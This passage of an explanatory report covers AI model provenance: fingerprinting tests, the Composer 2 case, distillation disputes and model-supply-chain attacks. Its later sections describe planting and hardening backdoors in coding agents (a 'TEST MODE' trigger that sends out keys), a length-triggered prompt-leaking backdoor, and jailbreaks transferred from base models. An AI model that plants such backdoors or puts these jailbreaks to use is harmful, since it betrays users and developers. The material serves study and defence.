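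IplanRio's correction also didn't reach every copy. tarruda's version credits both Nex-AGI and Qwen and has the Apache licence. But the page for another quantized copy, mitomtuna's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B NVFP4*, describes the model only as a post-trained Qwen 3.5, and Manusagents' copy still has the original card with the MIT licence. Someone who downloads either of these could build a product on Nex-AGI's work without seeing its name.

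## Identifying the model inside a product

Anyone who downloads a copy of Rio can still compare its weights with Nex-N2-Pro's, but users of a finished product often have no access to its model's weights. A phone app may contain its model as a file, which researchers can extract and examine. An online service keeps its model on a server, so outsiders can examine only its answers and whatever else the server happens to reveal.

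### Models taken out of Android apps

Much of the early work on this problem concerned phone apps, when most of the models in them were small networks for recognising images. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and looked for models in TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for phones. They unpacked each app, searched it for files with TFLite names, and ran each model on random data to check that it worked. They found 267 working models in 101 apps.

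To compare two models, they wrote each one as a sequence of layers, with each layer's name, shape and number format. They then looked for the longest series of layers that appears in both models in the same order:

structural similarity = 2 × matching layers / total layers in both models.

Two models with 30 and 28 layers, 27 of them in common, score 54/58, or 0.93. If a pair scored at least 0.8, the researchers also compared the weights. They took the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights and divided its length by the number of layers. This measure suits models whose developers retrained only the last few layers. If a developer fine-tuned every layer slightly, the score is zero.

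Of the 267 models, 234 had nearly the same structure as another model in the collection, and 213 of those had weights identical to those of at least one other model. Most of this duplication has an innocent explanation, since 182 of the models came directly from Google's Mobile Vision framework, a toolkit for app developers.

The researchers compared the remaining 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of pre-trained models. Forty-three of them, or 51%, had a structural similarity above 0.8 with a public model. (The paper's introduction gives 61%, which doesn't fit its counts.) Twenty-one of the 43 matched versions of MobileNet, a network Google designed for phones. Only six of the 43 shared more than 95% of their weights with the public version.

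*Smart at what cost?* (2021), another study of app models, found even more duplication. Only 318 models, or 19.1% of its collection, were unique by checksum. Of these, 9% shared at least a fifth of their weights with another. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51%, because it is for weights shared between apps, whereas the 51% is for structure shared with a public model.

Outside the Google framework, Huang and colleagues found seven pairs of identical models in different apps, but couldn't tell whether the models came from a common source or were stolen.

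### Preparing an attack on the public original

Knowing which public model an app uses can help an attacker. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless make a model give the wrong answer. Most methods for finding one calculate how the model's error J would change with each pixel of an image x:

x′ = x + ε × attack(∇J),

where ε keeps the change small. This calculation needs a model in a form that still allows training, which a file packaged for a phone usually doesn't. The public original does, and an image that fools the original often fools its fine-tunes too.

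Huang and colleagues tried this on ten app models derived from MobileNet, using ten images for each model and eleven attack methods. Attacks prepared on the matching public model succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 7% for attacks prepared on a randomly chosen public model.

| App and task | Weights shared with the original | Success with the original | Success with a random model |
|---|---|---|---|
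| Fresh Fruits, spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Tencent Map, road conditions | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| QQ browser, plants | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| Bei Ke, scenes | 81% | 28% | 2% |
| Palm Doctor, skin cancer | 98% | 57% | 31% |

*Five of the ten models.*

Across all ten, the correlation between similarity and success was 0.93. The success rates are probably a little too high. On one model, which identifies Pokémon characters, the random attacks succeeded on exactly two of the ten images with all eleven methods. The simplest explanation is that the model got those two images wrong even without an attack. Such mistakes would raise both averages, so they don't explain the gap between 23% and 7%.

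In *SoK*, a survey from July 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues list exploiting similarity to public models as a separate class of attack. They also list methods that reconstruct the missing gradients for the app's own model. An attacker who can reconstruct those gradients has less need to know where the model came from.

### ModelDiff: comparing reactions instead of weights

App developers can also encrypt a model or keep it on a server. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for image models that needs only the suspect model's outputs and works even if that model and its possible source do different jobs. Suppose an examiner thinks a flower classifier came from a public model that recognises everyday objects. The two models have different labels, so the examiner can't just check whether their answers agree.

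The examiner starts with about 100 ordinary images and makes an altered copy of each. The alterations are small, but they should change the public model's output as much as possible and push different images towards different outputs. With f as the public model, the examiner looks for the altered images x′ that give the highest

score = average of ‖f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)‖ + λ × average of ‖f(xᵢ′) − f(xⱼ′)‖,

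where λ is 0.5. Ordinary images alone wouldn't work as well, because any two competent classifiers treat two photographs of cats as similar. The altered images exploit the public model's own weak points, and a model made from it tends to inherit them.

The examiner then shows each pair of images to both models and records how far apart each model's two outputs are. The measure is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Each model now has a list of distances, and the similarity of the models is the cosine between their lists. With three invented pairs of images, the lists might look like this:

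| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Cosine with the public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flower classifier | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The flower classifier reacts strongly to the same alterations as the public model, even though it outputs flower names. Because distances are never negative, unrelated models can also get fairly high scores, much as unrelated normalization weights do. The examiner therefore runs the same test on several independent models and accepts a match only if the suspect scores higher than all of them.

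Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 144 pairs of related models by applying fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and distillation to two public image networks. They counted ModelDiff as correct on a related pair if it scored that pair higher than all 71 unrelated pairs in the same comparison group. It was correct for 132 pairs, or 91.7%.

ModelDiff's only failures were the twelve pairs in which the student had learned only from the teacher's outputs and had a different architecture, and it missed every pair of this kind. Another twelve students had the same architecture as their teachers and also learned from the teachers' internal features. The benchmark paired each of them with both its teacher and the public model that teacher was built from, and ModelDiff found all 24 pairs.

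The researchers reached 91.7% accuracy by using the public model's weights to design the altered images. An examiner without those weights has to change pixels at random and keep the changes that help. This method was 70% to 80% accurate after one to three hours. Further changes reduced accuracy because the altered images began to fool unrelated models too.

The team also used ModelDiff to compare 35 models from real Android apps with the public MobileNetV2. Nobody knew the models' true origins, so the researchers checked whether those with "MobileNet" in their file names formed a group. They did, but the name identifies a design, not the source of the weights. The trial therefore shows that the method runs on models from real apps, but it doesn't measure its accuracy on them. ModelDiff also can't determine which of two related models came first.

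### What has changed since 2021

Many apps now get their AI from a server. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) searched Android apps for web addresses and software packages as well as model files, and used a language model to identify which of these pointed to AI. Among 4,201 apps, it found 242% more AI apps than the best existing method, which matches keywords.

The study doesn't measure copying between models, and its method would be of limited use for that. An app that contacts OpenAI's server evidently uses an OpenAI service, but OpenAI can change the model behind that service without any change to the app. If an app contacts only its own developer's server, the server's address doesn't show whose model the app uses.

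Phones can also run much larger models than they could in 2021. The app in *Less Is More* (2026) offers two public language models, Google's Gemma 4 E2B at 2.6 gigabytes and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B at 0.6 gigabytes. If an app uses such a model unchanged, a hash of the file is enough to identify it. However, an app may download a file this large after installation, so a search of the app's package could miss it.

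Phone makers supply models with the operating system too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 1,137 model files and components from Apple's systems. All 22 of the iPad's files in one format were identical to the iPhone's, and 51 of the Apple TV's 100 compiled models were byte-for-byte copies of ones on other devices. Apple made these copies itself, so nobody disputes their origin, but copying a model also copies its faults. When the researchers added invisible characters to text messages, three copies of one message filter produced identical outputs.

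### Composer 2 and a name left in the server's response

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. According to techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), the company presented it as an in-house model. The launch post didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

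A developer who posts on X as Fynn made this public the same day. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Fynn's evidence was an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had left visible in a response from its API. In the published accounts, nobody compared the two models' outputs or asked Composer 2 who had made it, as Nex-AGI later did with Rio.

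Cursor quickly confirmed the link. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote, "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" in a reply that techbird365 quotes. Robinson added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have named Kimi and said Cursor would be clearer about this in future.

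Moonshot's response was less consistent. The blog post *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* describes messages that several Moonshot employees posted and soon deleted, saying that Cursor had not asked them for a licence. Moonshot's official Kimi account then said that Cursor was authorised to use the model through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses. Both statements could be true if the employees didn't know about an agreement made through another company.

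Robinson's figure means that Cursor used about three times as much computing power for its own training as Moonshot had used for the base. It doesn't mean that only a quarter of the model comes from Kimi, because training adjusts the existing weights rather than replacing them. Llemma, for example, still had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with Llama 2 after heavy training. Comparing Composer 2's weights with Kimi's public weights could measure how much of Kimi remains, but only Cursor could do this unless it published Composer 2's weights.

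The identifier was good evidence because Cursor had no obvious reason to falsify it. But Cursor could have hidden it by renaming one field, and an examiner would then have had to test the model's behaviour. The company's next model, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Testing a language model one token at a time

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, describes a test for models that an examiner can only query. Like the behavioural fingerprints of the company VAIL, the test relies on a model's behaviour, not its weights.

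The examiner sends the suspect model and a possible parent the same short, random prompts and records the most likely next token from each. The prompts must not have an obvious continuation. Almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt would mean nothing. Over T prompts, the agreement is

μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same token) / T.

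No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The examiner therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should resemble the possible parent in purpose and ability but can't be the suspect's ancestors. For a control with agreement μᵢ, the usual test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2q(1 − q)/T), where q = (μ + μᵢ)/2.

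A large z gives a small p-value, which means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

With many comparisons, some p-values will be small by chance, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls and a 5% error limit, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. The test reports a parent only if every p-value passes.

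Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 42% of prompts. There are three controls:

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | p with 1,000 prompts | p with 3,000 prompts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| B | 35% | 0.0006 | below 0.0000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 31% | 0.0000002 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0167 |

With 1,000 prompts, control A fails and the test reports no parent. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, all three pass because more prompts let the test detect smaller differences.

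The researchers tested the method on two groups of models from Hugging Face. One has ten base models and 100 derived models, with one to four billion weights each. The other has 57 base models and 383 derived ones, all with fewer than a billion weights. For each derived model, the method had to pick the parent from all the base models in the group.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
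|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95%, and recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Precision falls as the examiner collects more data because the p-value tests only whether the suspect really is closer to one model than to the others. Two models can be slightly closer because they were trained on similar text, and with enough prompts the test detects this difference too and wrongly counts it as descent.

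The controls matter just as much. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialised models for medicine and programming. If a suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, any other programming model will look like its parent.

An examiner can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree. The researchers kept one of every 64 prompts they generated, which cut the agreement between the two most similar base models from 64% to 16%. With this method, 500 selected prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. The selected prompts are no longer independent, so the p-values lose their mathematical guarantee.

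Composer 2 would be a hard case for this test. The test works best after light fine-tuning, but Cursor did most of the training itself. A product may also add hidden instructions to each message, so the next token depends on more than the tester's prompt. The researchers assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, and the largest models they tested had only four billion weights.

### Tracing images to a family of generators

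Images often circulate without access to the model that made them, so an examiner can't choose its inputs. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LineagePrint, a method that needs only a set of images from one source.

The method passes each image x through a network that distinguishes real photographs from generated ones, and records the network's internal features φ(x). It keeps the combinations of features that vary a lot between known generators but little among one generator's images. It then averages them over the set:

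fingerprint = average of Wᵀφ(x) − m.

W selects the combinations, and m is their average over other generated images that were resized and compressed in the same way. Subtracting m removes the traces of that processing. The distance between this fingerprint and a base model's measures how closely the two generators resemble each other.

For 25 models with a documented base, this distance had an AUROC of 0.92. The distance between a model and its own base was smaller than the distance between a model and a different base about 92% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

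Naming the right base is harder, because it has to match more closely than every other candidate. Using sets of 16 images, LineagePrint named the right base for 551 of 576 sets from eight models that developers had changed only lightly or merged. It named the right base for only 1 of 360 sets from five models trained heavily in a style such as anime or photorealism. An examiner who relied on the closest match would have assigned nearly all of those 360 sets to the wrong family or to none.

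The fingerprint reflects more than the architecture. Playground v2 has the same architecture as the image generator SDXL, but its makers trained it from scratch. Its distance from the SDXL family was 6.85, about the same as from two older Stable Diffusion families (7.02 and 6.46). Models within one family were 3.30 apart on average.

However, the fingerprint depends partly on components and settings that a developer can easily change. The decoder is the part of a generator that turns its internal numbers into a picture. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint assigned all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. When they used SDXL to generate images at 512 pixels, it no longer assigned any of them to SDXL. A provenance register would therefore need several fingerprints for each model.

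### Copied weights or copied answers

ModelDiff, the next-token test and LineagePrint all measure behaviour, and a developer can reproduce behaviour without copying weights. In the example with three controls, the suspect agreed with its possible parent on 42% of prompts. The suspect's developer might have fine-tuned the parent's weights, or trained a new network on a million of the parent's answers. Either would raise the agreement, so the percentage can't show which happened.

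In its benchmark, ModelDiff matched fine-tuned models, which contain their teacher's weights. It also matched the twelve distilled students that had their teachers' architecture, though the researchers had trained those students' weights from scratch. Its score alone therefore can't distinguish copied weights from distillation. A low score doesn't rule out distillation, since the test missed all twelve students with a different architecture. Even without deliberate distillation, two models may give similar answers because both learned from web pages that contain a popular chatbot's text.

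This problem affects a dispute between the United States and China over distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

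The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how much distillation had helped. An unnamed US official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Similar answers can't settle this, because they don't show how well a model would have done without the American data.

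OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so a rival would have to steal the weights to copy them. Distillation requires only access to the models' answers. If a Chinese developer has published its weights, an American company could compare them with its own to check for direct copying. Finding none would not refute the accusation of distillation.

Records are better evidence of distillation. The American company can check which accounts sent unusually many requests and whether their prompts look like a systematic attempt to collect training data. An examiner could search the Chinese developer's training data for exact copies of the answers those accounts received. A match would show that the developer trained on the American model's output, even if the finished models no longer sounded alike.

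## What copied models inherit, and how names mislead

A company that knows which base model its product uses can check whether that model's known faults affect the product. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the new model may keep the base model's weaknesses along with its abilities. A company can also download the wrong model because someone has taken over an abandoned account name or registered one that resembles a famous name. Comparing weights helps a lot with inherited faults but much less with misleading names.

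### Testing 105 pairs of models

Chen and colleagues, who took the census of declared relations on Hugging Face, write that when a new base model is malicious or unreliable, "every descendant inherits that risk". They also ran an experiment that tests this claim. They chose 105 relations between popular models (75 fine-tunes, 12 quantized copies, and 18 links between eight merges and their parents) and checked both models in each pair for three faults.

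| Fault | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model states things that its source text doesn't support | 10,000 passages based on news articles |
| Jailbreak | A user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse | 520 harmful requests |
| Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in the text it is processing | 4,900 cases from seven language tasks |

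The researchers sorted the fine-tunes by how much of the network the developer had trained. Light fine-tuning uses LoRA or other adapters, while full fine-tuning trains every weight. The table gives the median change in percentage points from base to derived model, with the range in brackets where the paper reports one.

| Fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
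| Light | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to 1) | 0 (−8 to 3) |
| Full | 19 | −6 (−21 to 7) | −3 (−15 to 36) | +22 (16 to 36) |
| Other or undocumented | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

*The ranges leave out some outliers.*

Lightly fine-tuned models behaved much like their bases. Full fine-tuning made models much easier to hijack with hidden instructions, but usually reduced hallucination slightly. Its effect on jailbreaks went both ways. The paper's summary says that full fine-tuning often amplifies jailbreak risk, which doesn't fit a median change of −3. (The paper's formula for the hallucination rate counts the faithful passages, but this is probably a slip, because the researchers treat a higher rate as worse.)

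Chen and colleagues recommend light fine-tuning to developers who put safety first. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two groups contain models that different people trained for different purposes. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same base model on the same data in both ways.

Quantization to eight or four bits mostly left the faults unchanged. At two bits, hallucination generally rose, especially in two small models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights. But those two also became harder to jailbreak and hijack, which may be because a small model at two bits follows all instructions less well, including harmful ones. The paper's introduction states the opposite about jailbreaks, but the detailed results are more reliable. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, changed little.

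Merged models were the least predictable. Their rates were usually close to those of either the best or the worst parent, and rarely close to the parents' average. Testing only one parent therefore reveals little about the merge. The experiment included only eight merges, so the pattern may not hold generally.

These results don't support the claim that every descendant inherits a base model's faults, but they don't refute it either, because the experiment compares only rates. If a base model and its fine-tune each comply with 100 of the 520 harmful requests, those may not be the same 100 requests. A better test would track a particular fault from the base model to its descendants.

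### Backdoors that survive further training

One such fault is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally except when its input contains a certain trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three Qwen models that write and run code. When these models read code with a comment containing the words "TEST MODE", they sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

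The researchers then adapted each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it on harmless programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 in a similar way.

Before this training, the backdoor worked every time. Afterwards it worked much less often, unless the attacker had prepared it to last.

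| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so differences of one or two points between the stages could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place.

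A short calculation explains how an attacker can harden a backdoor. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response. One step of the developer's training changes it to about

L − η × (g_b · g_c),

where η is the size of the step, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, and g_c is the gradient of the developer's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the developer's own training strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, training wears it away. Before releasing the model, the attacker therefore trains it some more, to lower L and to make the two gradients agree better. Zhan and colleagues did this without the developer's data, using other tasks of the same kind.

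The 30-billion-parameter model would probably have made a careful developer suspicious, because the clean version solved 33.7% of a set of 300 programming problems and the versions with a backdoor solved 5% to 7%. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, because even its clean version solved none of the problems.

A low success rate can still be dangerous. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked on 2 of 100 inputs after all the training. An attacker who could try 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

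*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a particular word. When the input reaches a certain length, the model reveals its system prompt. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

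Backdoors can also spread without copying weights. Chang and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation. They add that such studies don't show that every trait survives every kind of training, and the same caveat applies to the newer results. A descendant may inherit a backdoor, weakened or almost intact, so the developer can't assume that fine-tuning has removed it.

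### Attacks prepared on the base model

If a base model has a weakness and its weights are public, an attacker doesn't need to plant one. Huang and colleagues showed this for small image networks in an experiment with phone apps. More recent work has tested this on chat models.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight public chat models on five datasets each, then tested the fine-tunes with jailbreaks prepared using only the base models. They made the jailbreaks with GCG, a standard method that searches for a string of text that makes a model likely to begin its answer with agreement when added to a harmful request. Strings found on a fine-tune's own base worked significantly better than strings found on unrelated models, so the fine-tunes had inherited something specific from their bases.

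The researchers also developed PGP, a method for finding jailbreaks likely to survive fine-tuning. The attacker makes several fine-tunes of the public base model and records which jailbreaks work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier on the base model's activations to distinguish jailbreaks that carry over from those that don't, and uses it to adjust new prompts toward the ones that do. The table shows the average success on the five fine-tunes of four of the base models.

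| Base model | GCG, with access to the fine-tune | GCG, using only the base | PGP, using only the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 30% | 9% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8b | 35% | 12% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 44% | 17% | 89% |
| Baichuan2-7b | 70% | 40% | 86% |

PGP did better without access to the fine-tunes than GCG did with it, but this only means PGP is the stronger method. Another method, AutoDAN, succeeded every time on the DeepSeek fine-tunes when it had direct access. Knowing the base model also doesn't guarantee success. On the Llama-2-13b fine-tunes, an attack that only used other languages worked 25% of the time, compared with 9% for GCG on the base model.

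These fine-tunes are probably easier targets than many real products. The researchers trained them on well-known public datasets, and for each one, PGP learned from the other four. A company may train its model for much longer or check users' requests with a separate filter.

Attacks on models that also read images carry over less easily. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* that an image that jailbreaks a base model rarely works on a fully fine-tuned version. To find an image that would work on a range of similar models, they randomly varied the weights of the base model's image-reading part during the search. The attack then succeeded in over 86% of attempts against fine-tunes of two Qwen2-VL models. Some of that success may be due to the wording of the request, because the attack also told the model to start with "Sure, here is" and the researchers counted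 an answer as a success if it contained those words and no refusal.

An attack can carry over between models that don't share weights. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak transfers depends on how strong it is and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also made a model a better stand-in for a target by training it on the target's answers to harmless questions. A product whose weights match no public model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks prepared on another model.

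### Finding the affected descendants

When someone discovers a serious fault in a base model, the model's family tree shows which other models to test first. If the fault is found in a fine-tuned model instead, a security team can test its parent and, if the parent has the fault too, the parent's other descendants.

The declarations on Hugging Face are a poor basis for this search, since publishers of popular text models had declared only 69% of the relations Chen and colleagues found. The gaps add up along a chain. To find a model three steps from the base, the team needs all three links, and the chance that all three are declared is 0.69³, or 33%. Suppose a faulty base has 100 descendants at each of three steps:

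| Steps from the faulty base | Models | Found through declarations | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 31 |
| 2 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Half the affected family would get no warning. This estimate assumes that links are missing independently of one another, which is only roughly true, and 69% is probably too high for less popular models. But some publishers name the original base model directly, which makes their models easier to find.

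Chen and colleagues counted 13,725 models in the declared family of Llama-3.1-8B. If that is 69% of the true total, the declared family is missing about 6,200 models.

Comparing weights could find many of these. modelDNA takes about two minutes per model, and about 1.25 million models on Hugging Face had no declared relation in the census. Checking them all would take one computer almost five years, or a hundred computers 17 days. The team could greatly shorten the search by first discarding every model with an unsuitable architecture.

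The team could also accept weaker matches than someone accusing a rival of copying, because a false match only means spending time testing one more model. But those tests have to be thorough. If a descendant has inherited a backdoor that works 7% of the time, the team needs 42 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the record of a model's lineage is incomplete, the team may also check the wrong related models. For example, someone who relied on Rio 3.5's original model card would have ignored a warning about Nex-N2-Pro.

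Repairing the base model doesn't repair its descendants, because each has its own copy of the weights. Their developers have to find out that a correction exists, then either repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected base or fix their own models. Chen and colleagues found substantial updates to 145,445 models, but only 1,899 repositories used the Hugging Face field that links to a newer version.

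### When a base model disappears

Chen and colleagues also recorded which models appeared and disappeared over 17 weeks in 2025. In an average week, publishers added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. Only 127 of the deleted models had served as a base for others, but their removal left 528 models descended from them without a traceable origin.

When a base model is no longer available, an ordinary fine-tune of it still runs, but an adapter is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the base model. Even when the derived model runs, outsiders can no longer compare it with the original or check whether a newly discovered fault was already in the base model.

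Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep their own copies of important base models where the licence allows it. A stored fingerprint would take up much less space and would be enough to recognise a descendant later, but it could not be used to restore an adapter or test the parent for a fault.

### Account names that someone else can register

A model replaced by another under the same name is a worse problem than a missing model, because it is harder to notice. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's account name and its own name, as in "oldlab/reader". If the owner of "oldlab" deletes the account, anyone can register that name and publish a different "reader". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse.

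The switch is hardest to notice after a transfer. Suppose another company buys Oldlab and moves the model to "newlab/reader". Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working without edits. Newlab then deletes the empty "oldlab" account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads a model called "reader". The redirect stops, and those programs receive the stranger's model. If the owner deletes the account without transferring the model first, programs fail until someone takes over the name, which gives their developers a chance to react.

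Unit 42 looked for abandoned names in several services. In two of them, it registered a name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to Unit 42's server.

| Where | What Unit 42 found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI | Models with deleted authors were still marked as verified, and the test gave access to the container running the model | Google now scans daily and blocks such models |
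| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry | The test gave access to the machine running the model, with that machine's permissions | None described |
| Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site | Several models with reusable names | None described |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects that refer to reusable names | Each project has to correct its own code |

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025 and also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* mentions a response only from Google. Unit 42 removed its test code after each demonstration. Its report shows that the method works but doesn't describe any criminal use of it.

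Daily scans reduce the problem but don't solve it, because a program that requests the model directly from Hugging Face bypasses Google's check. Counting deleted base models doesn't show how many names are at risk, because a publisher can delete a model but keep the account, and then nobody else can use the name.

### Names that only look familiar

Typosquatting is registering a name that resembles a well-known one. A 2025 survey compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, of which 10.4% (about 164) showed suspicious and harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organisation names, it also found 302 lookalikes, 4.8% of which showed clear malicious intent.

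Most lookalikes were therefore not shown to be harmful, which is unsurprising because people on the site normally name a fine-tune after its base model. The survey could miss harmful copies of models outside the top 100. A similar name is a reason to check the publisher, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

Popularity is no better as a guide. In May 2026, a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers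 almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

A larger campaign began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The script ran if the user had allowed the repository's Python code to run, which some models require. Two commercial scanners used by Hugging Face didn't flag it, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was neither.

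Switching that setting off was the standard advice, but for a time it wasn't enough. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in the Transformers library, which Pluto Security disclosed in June. An attacker could put instructions in a model's configuration file, and the library would run them when it loaded the model normally, even with the setting off. This flaw was in the loading software. Neither it nor the ZeroMQ flaw that spread between inference servers through copied code had anything to do with the weights.

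### Working weights beside harmful code

A harmful package can also contain a good model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The number of victims may be lower than the 2400+ in the title, since one person can download a file several times. Düzgün searched for particular tricks in GGUF files, so five isn't the total number of harmful repositories on Hugging Face.

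Two of the five came from a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k. A GGUF file begins with a table listing where each tensor is, and programs read only those parts, so the campaign's author could add a Windows program after the last tensor without affecting the model. The file also contains a chat template, which arranges each conversation into the text that the model receives. Some days after uploading the models, the author changed the template to make the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running it would unpack and start the hidden program, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

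Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can remove the hidden program and the harmful template without changing any weights, so a weight comparison would give the same result for the infected and clean files. For example, modelDNA samples only the tensors, so it could identify the model's base correctly and miss both the program and the template.

A close match can show which base a model came from, but not that its weights are safe. A backdoor added by light fine-tuning would normally change the weights very little, so the cosine similarity with the original could stay near 1.

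### What each check can catch

Unit 42 recommends "pinning", or requesting one exact version of a model instead of the latest. Hugging Face identifies each version by a hash. A stranger who takes over the account can't reproduce that hash with different files, so a pinned request fails instead of fetching the new model. Unit 42 also advises companies to scan important models and keep their own copies, which still work after the original disappears.

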